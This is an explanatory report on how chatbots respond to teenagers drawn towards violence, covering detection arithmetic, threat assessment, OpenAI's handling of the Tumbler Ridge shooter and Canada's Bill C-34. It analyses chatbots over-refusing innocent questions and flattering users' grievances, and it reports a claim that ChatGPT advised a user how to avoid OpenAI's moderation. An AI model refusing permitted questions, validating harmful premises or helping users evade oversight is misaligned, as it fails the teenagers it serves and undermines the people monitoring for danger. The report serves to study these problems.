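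Limits on simulated intimacy may keep a lonely teenager from depending on a chatbot, and may lead him to give less weight to what it tells him. AIBM (2025), an American institute that studies boys and men, lists emotional dependence and displaced friendships among the risks of companion chatbots for boys. It also says they may relieve loneliness and give boys a place to practise social skills. The link between simulated intimacy and violence is an inference, mostly from the case of Chail, who was 19 and so not a minor.

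### Patterns across many messages

Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, on 24 November 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) explains why Ofcom's paper looks beyond individual harmful messages. A child might repeatedly ask a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. No single reply would be objectionable, but the child could come to rely on the chatbot and stop talking to the friends. The article concludes that safety tests should cover long conversations, and that blocking certain words or topics cannot show that a conversation is suitable for a child.

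A boy could vent his resentment of one classmate every night for two weeks without writing anything that a filter would catch. A filter that reads each message separately would also miss the gradual drift that ISD recorded within conversations. To notice such a change, a company has to assess the whole conversation, and perhaps several together.

If a parent switches off a chatbot's memory, it cannot build on a grievance that a boy raised last week, which removes one way in which sycophancy could grow. But it also cannot recognise that he has complained about the same classmate 14 times. A company could run a separate safety check across his chats without giving the chatbot memory, but that would mean analysing a child's private conversations over weeks.

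Evidence from real teenagers is limited here too. Children of the Digital Age describes an earlier study of young people's chatbot conversations in which the researchers could see what the users typed but not the replies. Such a study can show that teenagers bring up violence, but not whether the chatbot calmed them or encouraged them.

### Characters modelled on killers

Character.AI has hosted characters based on serial killers such as John Wayne Gacy and Jeffrey Dahmer, on school shooters, and on Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of an American health insurer. Allen says thousands of people have talked to such characters, but warns against exaggerating what this means. Most users are probably curious, or part of a long-standing, odd subculture of people fascinated by murderers. He finds no reason to think that the chats generally lead to violence, and compares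 the worry to earlier fears about video games.

Data on online searching support this, since an interest in gore was a weaker sign of radical attitudes than an interest in radical groups. Talking to a chatbot that imitates Jeffrey Dahmer is likewise a poor sign that someone supports a cause or plans an attack.

A better argument for restricting these characters is that a sycophantic copy of a killer could give an admirer the approval he most wants. Matt Kriner, who directs the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism, described would-be attackers who had built chatbots of the two Columbine school shooters and talked to them. People who admire those killers tend to treat them as saints. Allen's own worry is about a flattering chatbot and a very isolated user.

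Restriction also deprives teenagers of little, because a pupil who wants to know what happened at Columbine can ask a general-purpose chatbot or open a book. No study considered here has compared teenagers who talk to such characters with similar teenagers who do not, so the benefit of restriction is a guess and probably small. Deleting characters by name would miss misspelt names and private copies. OpenAI bars violent role play for teenagers, which does not depend on a list of names but applies only to users OpenAI believes are under 18.

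### People offline

Under OpenAI's principles, the chatbot should encourage teenagers to turn to people they trust, and research on real adolescents gives this some support. Young people with involved parents tend to be less radicalised, and in the isolation experiment, contact through a screen did not fully replace meeting people. Neither finding shows that a chatbot's suggestion leads anyone to talk to a person.

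The way a chatbot suggests that a teenager talk to someone probably matters. A standard line about "a trusted adult" takes the company little effort, and a boy who has seen it ten times will skip over it. Asking which teacher he gets on with would make him think of a particular person. The chatbot should also avoid suggesting parents automatically, since his father may have taught him his hateful views.

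### Four replies to one boy

Suppose a 15-year-old called Ben writes that he has lost his place in the school football team after two years, that his friends no longer invite him out, and that the refugee kids are to blame because they get everything handed to them. He does not mention violence.

The chatbot could tell the teenager that it can't discuss this and that he should speak to a trusted adult. This avoids saying anything harmful, but it leaves his explanation unchallenged and may suggest to him that he has found a truth nobody is allowed to mention. ISD's analysts rated such replies riskier than those that challenged the user.

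An agreeable chatbot might tell a disappointed teenager, "That's so unfair. No wonder you're angry when they always get put first." The first sentence is sympathetic, and harmless if it refers only to his disappointment. The second treats his theory that "they" always get put first as fact. If he later makes a worse claim based on that theory, the chatbot will already have agreed with its premise.

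A lecture would correctly tell Ben that blaming refugees is a harmful stereotype and that everyone deserves respect, but it would ignore the football team. It would probably score as well as any other reply on ISD's scale, since it rejects the harmful premise. The scale rates only the chatbot's reply, so it wouldn't show whether Ben wrote back.

The fourth reply could be: "Losing your place after two years sounds horrible, and so does being left out. I don't think the refugee kids did that to you, though. Your coach picks the team. Did he say why?" It acknowledges the two things that hurt and disputes that the refugee kids are to blame. The final question points him towards the person who can explain the decision.

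Ben might reply that the coach gave his place to a refugee boy. The chatbot wasn't there, so it should accept that this may be true. It can still point out that one refugee boy taking his place does not show that refugees get everything. If Ben wrote that the boy deserves to get hurt, the chatbot should say bluntly that hurting him would be wrong, ask whether Ben is thinking of doing it, and urge Ben to speak to someone that day.

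Existing research supports the fourth reply only indirectly, through correlations and expert ratings. Testing it on teenagers would be easier than most research on extremism, since nobody would have to see propaganda. Researchers could show the four replies to a few hundred 15-year-olds, with their parents' consent, and record which they found fair, which they would answer, and whether their opinion of the group changed.

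### The case against heavy restriction

Most children use chatbots for ordinary things. Ofcom's latest survey covered 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17, and 81% of those who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Children of the Digital Age reports that 53% of these users had done so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, and Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 35% used one every day. In Australia, eSafety's *Talking to machines* surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in early 2026 and found that 78% had used an AI assistant but only 8% had used an AI companion. Restricting every teenager therefore mostly affects those who have done nothing worrying.

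Many teenagers have good reasons to ask about extremism. It comes up in lessons on history, religion and politics, and Pew found that about one in five American teenagers get news from chatbots. A teacher would want a child who sees a hateful claim on TikTok to ask a chatbot whether it is true, provided the chatbot answers well. If it refuses, the child may go back to TikTok for an answer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that teenagers ask a chatbot 10,000 questions about extremist groups in a month, and that 100 of these come from someone drawn to such a group. A cautious chatbot that refused 80% of those 100 and 10% of the rest would refuse 80 worrying questions and 990 innocent ones, so about 93% of its refusals would go to teenagers who aren't drawn to such a group. The other 80 refusals may not help either, since general information about a group is easy to find elsewhere, and a refusal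 gives the teenager no criticism of the group.

Some children may have nobody else to ask. The *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), by the British online safety charity Internet Matters, found that 23% of children who used chatbots had sought advice from them, and 15% said they would rather talk to a chatbot than to a person. These figures suggest that some children rely too much on chatbots, but also that a refusal may come at the only moment when a child is willing to raise a subject.

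Publicity can also discourage teenagers from asking a chatbot for help. The Associated Press reported the August launch under the headline *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026). A suicidal teenager might believe the headline and never ask, even though OpenAI's rules have the chatbot direct suicidal teenagers to help, which it can hardly do without discussing suicide.

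Measuring how often teenage modes refuse harmless questions would help settle how strict they should be. OpenAI says its under-18 tests show how its models perform in challenging cases involving sensitive content, but its announcement doesn't include the number of harmless requests refused. Without that number, a company's score for blocking harmful requests is hard to interpret.

Ofcom may eventually provide independent evidence. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) announced research on chatbot services and a separate study in which staff will run fictional accounts of 13-to-17-year-olds on social media and video platforms to see what those platforms show them. If its researchers also run such accounts on chatbots, they could include Ben's complaint and a pupil's essay question in the same test.

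## Can warning signs in chats identify the few who will act?

Suppose Ben, the boy who lost his place in the football team, tells the chatbot that he is going to hurt the boy who replaced him. Even if the chatbot replies well, somebody at the company may have to judge from the text whether Ben means it. Researchers know a fair amount about what young attackers reveal beforehand, but they learned it from court files, school records and interviews, not chat logs.

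### What attackers tell other people

Threat assessors call it leakage when a would-be attacker reveals the intention to others before the attack. The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) covers 41 attacks at American schools between 2008 and 2017 and analyses the behaviour of 35 of the attackers in detail. All 35 had done something that worried other people or should have worried them, and 27 (77%) had threatened their targets or shared their intention to attack. Nineteen did so in the last two days before the attack, and 13 in the last hour.

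Of the 35 attackers, 31 had said something worrying in person, 20 had sent worrying electronic messages to particular people, and 17 had posted worrying messages online. In 23 cases, other people saw a threat, a weapon or something equally serious and did not report it. Some were afraid, some did not believe the attacker, and some thought they had talked him out of it.

Ahlig, Allwinn and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors in Cases of Severe Targeted Violence*, studied 11 attacks at German schools between 1999 and 2013. The first leakage came between 70 days and nearly six years before the attack, and in every case somebody had already seen another warning sign. An earlier study of the same attacks found that school staff had noticed something in all 11 cases and responded appropriately in two.

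Warning signs are even more common in averted plots. Ahlig and colleagues cite a 2021 Secret Service study of averted school attacks, in which 94% of the plotters had told others something about the plan. Those plots were discovered because people reported worrying behaviour, and friends and classmates most often saw the messages. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* also found leakage significantly more often in averted attacks than in completed ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a plot that nobody hears about is unlikely to be stopped.

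Leakage seems to be less common among mass shooters in general. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) found that nearly half of 170 American perpetrators had leaked their plans. Those who did were more likely to be suicidal and to have had counselling, so the researchers suggest that leakage may be a cry for help.

### Why a common sign can be a poor predictor

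The 77% figure is the share of school attackers who make threats or reveal their plans. A company reading chats needs to know what share of teenagers who make threats go on to attack, which is far lower. Ahlig and colleagues cite four threats per school across 16,845 Texas schools between 2021 and 2022, or about 67,000 threats. Berlin's police registered only 0.02 per school in 2019. The gap probably reflects differences in reporting as much as in pupils' behaviour, but even in Berlin threats vastly outnumber attacks.

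Threat assessors look for eight warning behaviours, and two studies have compared people who became violent with people who only caused alarm. The first, summarised by Ahlig and colleagues, compared school attackers with pupils who had said something threatening or worrying without meaning to act. The second, *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 257 adults who had threatened someone, some of whom then became violent.

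| Warning behaviour | More common in school attackers than in pupils who caused alarm (31 people) | Among the strongest predictors of violence (257 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Yes | Yes |
| Fixation on a person or cause | Yes | No |
| Identifying with attackers or warriors | Yes | No |
| A first act of violence, unrelated to the plan | Yes | Yes |
| A burst of activity related to the target | No | Yes |
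| Leakage to a third party | No | No |
| Feeling that violence is the only option left | Yes | No |
| A direct threat to the target | No | No |

Leakage and direct threats are the easiest signs to find in a chat, but neither distinguished the groups in either study. This was partly inevitable for the adults, since all of them had made a threat. Preparation and a first act of violence distinguished the groups best. Among the adults, each was associated with roughly triple the odds of violence, as was a burst of activity. A chat log may show preparation if a boy asks for practical help, but it will show a first act of violence only if he mentions it.

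Neither study is strong evidence about teenagers on chatbots. The school comparison was very small, and the adults in the other study were volunteers from an online job site who described their own behaviour. Many of those who never became violent had also shown several warning behaviours.

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Ahlig and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting only behaviours that other people had noticed at the time, and they still recorded 1,141, about 100 for each attacker. The earliest dated from when one of them was four years old, an age at which nobody could have recognised a future attacker. The researchers conclude that most warning behaviours can be understood only by knowing about the rest of a pupil's life.

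### Nine true alarms and 10,000 false ones

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million teenage users, 10 of whom are planning an attack. (The earlier example of 10 in 100,000 counted everyone who would one day attack.) A detector that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would raise nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

Human reviewers then read the flagged chats. If they dismiss 99% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismiss one real planner, 8 real planners and 100 harmless teenagers remain. Even with reviewers this accurate, about 93% of the remaining cases are false positives.

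The table changes one assumption at a time. Reviewers discard 99% of the false alarms in every row except the last, and they mistakenly discard one in nine true alarms in every row.

| What changes | True and false alarms before review | True and false alarms after review | Share of remaining cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 and 10,000 | 8 and 100 | 7% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% | 9 and 100,000 | 8 and 1,000 | 0.8% |
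| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 and 1,000 | 8 and 10 | 44% |
| Detector catches only half the planners | 5 and 10,000 | 4 and 100 | 4% |
| 100 users are planning an attack | 90 and 10,000 | 80 and 100 | 44% |
| Reviewers discard only 90% of false alarms | 9 and 10,000 | 8 and 1,000 | 0.8% |

Catching more of the teenagers who are planning violence saves lives but does little to raise the chance that an alarm is correct. That chance depends mainly on how often the detector and the reviewers mistake harmless teenagers for planners, and on how many planners there are.

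An error rate of 0.1% per user is also hard to achieve, because a teenager may send 1,000 messages a year. If the detector judged every message separately and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them at random, it would flag about 63% of harmless users at least once a year. To flag only 0.1% of harmless users a year, it could wrongly flag only one message in a million.

### When somebody has already raised a concern

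School threat assessment teams have far better odds of identifying pupils who will act than the hypothetical detector does, largely because they start with pupils whom somebody has already reported. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026) covers 14,126 cases in Florida, of which 1,533 (10.9%) led to an attack. Most were minor, and only 38 caused serious injury.

The teams sorted threats into transient ones, which they judged not to be serious, and substantive ones, which called for protective action. About a third of the substantive threats led to an attack, compared with fewer than a tenth of the transient ones. The sorting therefore had some predictive value, though most pupils who made substantive threats did not attack anyone. Some may have held back because the school stepped in, so the figures probably understate how well the teams judged.

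Underrating a threat can be fatal. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of what follows school threat assessments, describes a Denver pupil who killed another pupil and himself in 2013 after a team had rated him a low-level risk. Threat assessment teams already knew of four of the 35 attackers whom the Secret Service studied, and had rated two of them low risk. In one of those two cases, 15 pupils had reported threats a boy had made on a school bus. The team interviewed him, his family, classmates and teachers, and an officer who checked his home for weapons found only paintball guns. The team learned that he had spoken of a "dream of killing students", but still rated him 4 on a scale where 1 was the highest risk and 5 the lowest. A reviewer at a chatbot company would have far less information than that team had.

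### Tools that nobody has tested on teenagers

Professionals who assess suspected extremists often use a checklist to guide their judgement. The best studied is the TRAP-18, whose 18 signs include the eight warning behaviours above. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies of six such tools, published up to the end of 2021. None included children or adolescents. None scored people first and then waited to see who became violent, so none tested whether the tools could predict an attack.

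In four studies with a total of 238 participants, TRAP-18 scores had a pooled correlation of 0.62 with having committed extremist violence, compared with about 0.3 to 0.5 for established tools that predict ordinary violence and reoffending. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues are suspicious of the higher figure because the samples were small and the assessors were scoring people whose history was already known. One of the four studies included only two people who had been violent.

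Even a tool this good would fail as a filter for the general population. In one of the four studies, a randomly chosen attacker had an 88% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-attacker. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, such a tool can catch about 80% of attackers while wrongly flagging about 20% of everyone else. That may help police choose among 80 known extremists, but among 10 million teenagers it would wrongly flag about 2 million.

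The results also depend on who uses the checklists. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 when researchers used them, but one study of practitioners found values as low as 0.47. The review also includes a British checklist that gave school shooters much lower scores than Islamists or right-wing extremists, possibly because of its developers' assumptions about ideology. A company that adapted such a checklist to chats would probably be worst at detecting nihilistic violence.

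### Software that reads pupils' accounts

The closest real counterpart to a detector in a chatbot is the software that thousands of American school districts already use to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Lurye (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Over ten months, the program Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Homework caused over 200 of these false alarms. Gaggle also flagged a pupil for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

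Alert rates vary widely between school districts. Nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10%, had a Gaggle alert in one year in the district that includes the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, in Washington state, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the arts school it was about one pupil in four, including a girl who had written a mildly violent short story. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, the safety programme received nearly 500 alerts in four years, or roughly 0.1% of pupils a year. The Polk figure may include only the alerts that somebody thought worth passing on.

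The 0.1% in the worked example is therefore optimistic for software working alone. If a chatbot company flagged 10% of its 10 million teenage users, it would have a million people to review. But these school programs also look for self-harm, bullying and nudity, so software that looked only for planned violence should raise fewer alarms.

The Knight Institute, a free-speech litigation group at Columbia University, lists other odd triggers found in public records, including pupils flagged for visiting pages with the text of Genesis, *Romeo and Juliet* and material on Martin Luther King Jr. Better software would avoid many of these mistakes, and a modern language model can usually distinguish a Shakespeare play from a threat. However, the published research considered here does not report comparable error rates for such models on real teenagers' chats.

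The Lawrence figures show how often the software was wrong when it raised an alarm, but not how many pupils in danger it missed. To estimate that, researchers would have to check a random sample of the accounts it did not flag, and for planned attacks the sample would have to be enormous.

### Finding teenagers who need help

If a company looked for young people in trouble, a much larger share of its alarms would be correct, because far more young people are in trouble than will act. Suppose that 1% of the 10 million teenagers, or 100,000, urgently need an adult's help because they are suicidal, a violent group is blackmailing them, or they are drifting towards violence. The detector from the first example would raise 90,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about nine in ten would be correct.

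That detector is unrealistically accurate, because distress is harder to define than a plan to attack a school. One that caught half of these teenagers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise 50,000 true alarms and 99,000 false ones. About a third of its alarms would be right, close to the share that officials in Lawrence did not dismiss. Reading all 149,000 at ten minutes each would take about 14 people a full year. A large company could afford that, but the 50,000 teenagers correctly flagged would also need help.

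A false alarm about an attack may still reveal another real problem. A boy who writes that he will shoot his classmates, but never would, may be suicidal or badly bullied. The link between leakage and suicidality among mass shooters makes this more plausible. In Lawrence, school officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

The response has to match the aim. An error rate that is tolerable when the chatbot only asks a teenager how he is, or suggests someone to talk to, would be indefensible if every alarm sent police to his door. In Polk County the alerts led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. These might have been timely rescues or seriously harmed frightened children, and we cannot tell which from the count alone.

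### What a chat log adds and what it lacks

A chat log can hold months of a teenager's messages, each with its date and time, and may include things he would not tell a friend. The company doesn't have to rely on a classmate coming forward. Most importantly, the log may contain requests for practical help. These are closer to preparation, the sign that did well in both comparisons, than angry remarks are, however many there are.

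In at least one apparent case, software picked out a future attacker months ahead. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged a user's account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025. The company closed the account without telling the police, and in February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Without the number of harmless users the same system flagged, however, the case is weak evidence of how reliable such flags are.

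Varga argues that private conversations with a chatbot give friends and threat assessment teams nothing to notice until very late. If teenagers began to confide in chatbots instead of classmates, the leakage that has exposed so many plots would reach only the company. The worry is reasonable, but no study has shown such a shift, and an attacker can confide in a chatbot and still reveal plans to other people. The Finnish boy who planned his stabbings with a chatbot had also allegedly shared a manifesto. Varga has developed a product that monitors chatbot conversations, and so has an interest in concluding that they need monitoring.

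The greatest weakness of chat logs is that the same words can be a plan, a story, a joke or an essay. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked in a school chat that they would kill all the Mexicans, and police arrested her. Her message included a target and a day, as a real threat might. Only the earlier teasing showed that it was a joke, and a detector that judged one message at a time would miss the teasing.

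A chatbot that ignored fiction and homework would raise fewer false alarms, but it could miss real warning signs, since 12 of the 35 American school attackers had expressed worrying thoughts in school assignments, such as violent essays or drawings. A threat assessment team can ask a student's English teacher what the assignment was, whether the student has friends, and whether there is a gun at home, whereas a chatbot can only ask the user, who may lie or may be a sibling of the student.

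Varga recommends following changes over weeks, such as a narrowing grievance or a growing interest in methods. This fits the evidence that warning behaviours tend to occur together, and it would probably avoid flagging the girl in Tennessee. It might still flag a boy who spends a month writing a horror novel, because his questions would also become darker and more specific as he neared the climax.

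## When should a company tell parents or the police about a chat?

When a reviewer at a chatbot company finds a flagged chat worrying, the company has to decide whom to tell, if anyone. OpenAI made that decision in June 2025 about a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The case has since led to an apology and dozens of legal claims, and has influenced a bill now before Canada's parliament.

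### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge user

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February, 16 days after the shooting. An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. They decided that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI closed the account. They did not call the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

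The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed this one. The company found the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

What happened inside the company is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that staff debated alerting the police but decided against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A complaint in a Californian court alleges that the company rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has confirmed that people reviewed the account, but not that anyone recommended a referral. Its chief executive,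 Sam Altman, later apologised in a local newspaper for not alerting the police.

Debate among reviewers is normal in a borderline case and would not show the company was careless. Two rejected recommendations would be more serious, because they would mean that people who had read the chats thought the case met the threshold for reporting.

In its defence, OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures may show that the chatbot usually behaved as intended, though Bot Mutiny also cites a Mother Jones report that the chatbot advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation. The figures also show how little a recommendation can achieve when nobody checks whether the user has followed it. After a few dozen such replies, the repetition was a reason for a person to review the chats again.

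### How imminent a threat has to be

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because a user may be close to violence without discussing the target, means or timing in a chat. She added that the company would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today.

The looser test should flag more dangerous people, but also more harmless ones. Details such as a target and a date indicate preparation, which is a better warning sign than a threat alone. Without those details, reviewers rely more on a user's anger or fixation and on their own judgement. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, which may make up for some of the lost precision. O'Leary gave no figures for how many users the company refers, so outsiders cannot judge this trade-off.

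Her assurance about the June account is also weaker than it sounds, since anyone who knows that the user killed eight people will find the earlier chats alarming. OpenAI could test the new criteria by mixing those chats with several hundred from other accounts it closed for violence, and giving them all to reviewers who don't know the case. The criteria would look good if the reviewers referred the June account and five others, but would be much less useful to the police if they referred it and 200 others.

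O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so it probably began before the shooting. OpenAI could have used the new criteria to reread the accounts it had recently closed. According to OpenAI, it would then have reported this user. In the letter, OpenAI promises to work more closely with the Canadian government on the criteria, establish direct contacts with Canadian police, detect returning users better, and periodically check the thresholds of its automated detectors. It does not promise to reread old cases.

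About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so the reviewers may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. But that judgment did not protect the victims. Some young attackers disclose their intentions years ahead, and others only in the last days or hours. A company that waits until an attack is imminent to alert parents or the police will not report the early disclosures and will have little time to act on the late ones.

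How imminent a threat is tells us more about how fast the company should act, and whom it should contact, than about whether it should tell anyone. If a serious threat has no date, the company has time to get a second opinion and perhaps call a parent, but if the threat is for the next morning, the only option is to call the police.

When a company closes an account without telling anyone, it loses track of the user and nobody else starts watching. This user opened another account, and according to OpenAI she later wrote that she would use another AI model. Most people banned for violent content are probably harmless, so it would be wrong to report them all. But before closing an account, reviewers could at least ask whether they would be comfortable if nobody outside the company ever learned of the chats.

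### OpenAI's current procedure

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives the fullest public description of the procedure. Software flags an account, and a trained reviewer reads the chat alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find that the user has broken the rules, or pass it on. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

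In 2025 the company had said only that it "may refer" such cases, according to a statement Al-Sibai quoted in the news site Futurism. The newer wording is firmer but still includes the word "imminent". The April statement doesn't give the number of flagged accounts, investigations or referrals, and it sets no separate criteria for referring minors to the police. The same test apparently applies to a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old, although O'Leary's letter offered to develop shared practices that take account of young people.

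OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the chatbot directs them to helplines, and the company does not automatically tell the police, out of respect for their privacy. This policy is sensible for someone who threatens only himself, but harder to apply to a boy who writes that he wants to die and take his classmates with him. Mass shooters who leaked their plans were more often suicidal than those who did not leak them, so a reviewer who specialises only in suicide or only in violence could miss the other danger.

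Police can also approach the company. OpenAI (2025) says it releases user data to governments only under valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. This policy does not commit the company to volunteering anything. British Columbia's attorney general said the company refused to give the provincial government the user's chat history after the shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

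### Alerts to parents

It is unclear whether safeguards for minors could have applied to the Tumbler Ridge user. O'Leary did not give the user's age in June 2025, and EconoTimes' word "teenager" fits both a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old. Even if the user was 17, no system existed to alert a parent, because OpenAI introduced parental controls only in the autumn of 2025 and age prediction in January 2026.

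OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's and adjust the teenager's settings, but not read the chats. If software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message, push notification or all three. The notice contains only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

Many teenagers who are drifting towards violence do not seem acutely distressed. A boy who has decided that his classmates deserve to die may sound calm, or even pleased with himself. His chats might not lead to a parental alert or, if he hasn't mentioned a plan, to a police referral. The April statement does not explain what happens to a minor in this position. Parents could be most useful in cases like his, since there may still be months in which to act.

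Parents also receive alerts only if their account is linked to their teenager's, and those who don't know that their teenager uses chatbots are unlikely to have set this up. If, to use invented figures, 40% of teenagers have a linked account, 80% of their worrying chats take place on it, and OpenAI detects half of those, parents would receive an alert in 16% of cases. Parents who link accounts are probably more involved, and the children of involved parents tend to be less radicalised anyway.

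In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, published a test of the system. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*, the researchers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. They found significant gaps in the protections and judged the product an unacceptable risk to young users. Some serious conversations about mental health triggered no parental alert.

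Invented teenagers are more useful for testing alerts than for testing a chatbot's replies, because researchers can check whether an alert reached the parent but can only guess whether a reply would calm a real boy. However, OpenAI's reviewers consider a user's behaviour over time, and a researcher's account may have little history. The missed alerts were also about mental health, so they are only indirect evidence about violence. Finally, counting missed alerts doesn't measure false alarms, so a company could pass such a test by alerting parents to every sad message.

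Parents who set up alerts may assume that no alert means all is well. They could then be less watchful than parents who never linked an account, which is dangerous if the system misses many serious cases. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing how many alerts it sends and how often the system misses serious cases in the company's own tests.

### What Canadian law would require

Canada has not required companies to report threatening chats to the police. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and would turn to amendments in the new year.

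Section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the main clause on dangerous chats, applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, or to do something that could kill or seriously injure somebody. The chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available at that moment. *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, calls this almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

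The clause requires little of the company, which would not need to know the user's name or age, or whether he is serious. The girl in Tennessee whose joke led to her arrest would have received a helpline number instead. But an abrupt interruption might also end a conversation in which a good reply was starting to work. It is also unclear which crisis line would suit a boy who wants to kill other people, since many exist to prevent suicide.

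Section 58 only requires companies to disclose their practices on notifying the police. A company would have to tell a new regulator its criteria "if any" for notifying the police about a risk of death or serious injury, as well as how many notifications it made, to which forces and in what circumstances. A company with no criteria could comply by saying so. DLA Piper reads this as a duty to publish policies and statistics rather than to report incidents.

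Disclosure would still be useful, because people could compare the practices of competing companies. If one company reported 12 users a year and another of similar size reported 3,000, both could be asked to explain the difference. Section 52 would also let the government add measures by regulation for users who express an intention to kill or injure. The wording looks broad enough to include a duty to notify the police, though the government has not proposed one.

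The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* raises the opposite worry from the families', arguing that the bill would expose more private chats to police review. This could happen even without a legal duty to refer chats, because a company that must publish its referral numbers may refer more of them to avoid looking careless. This is a reason to publish the number of unfounded referrals along with the total.

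British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that somebody would be accountable when AI is involved (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Later that month the prime minister, Mark Carney, said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that he might have meant either C-34 or a separate law.

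Canada already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. A reviewer who sees an abusive image is usually looking at evidence of a past crime, whereas one who reads "I'm going to hurt him" has to predict whether a crime will happen. If the law punished companies for failing to report but never for reporting too much, they would have a strong incentive to send the police even doubtful cases.

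American state laws have mostly taken a different approach. The main duties in California's and New York's new chatbot laws concern age checks, product features and users in distress.

### What each choice requires a company to know

Ben, the 15-year-old who lost his place in the football team, has written that he is going to hurt the boy who replaced him. Some of the company's options would require it to know more about Ben than other options would.

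| Choice | What the company needs to know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | Nothing | Nobody who could help learns of the danger |
| Suggest a helpline or a trusted person | That the chat is worrying, and roughly where Ben lives | Ben ignores the suggestion |
| Tell a parent | That Ben is a minor, who his parent is, and that his home is safe | The parent is part of the problem |
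| Tell an adult Ben has chosen | A name and contact details that Ben gave beforehand | Ben has named nobody, or somebody who will keep quiet |
| Tell his school | Which school he attends, and who there handles threats | The message reaches the wrong school or the wrong person |
| Tell the police | Who and where he is, and strong signs that he means it | Officers treat a child who was boasting as a danger |

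The school is in some ways the best recipient, because its staff know both boys and can find out what happened in the football team. But it is also the one a chatbot company is least equipped to contact. Ben may never have named his school, and if the company guessed it from the name of a town, it could tell the wrong school about him.

OpenAI announced in April that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would contact if the user seemed to need support. A version for teenagers would be useful, particularly if they could name someone other than a parent. A teenager who chose an aunt or a coach in a calm moment might be less angry when that person rang.

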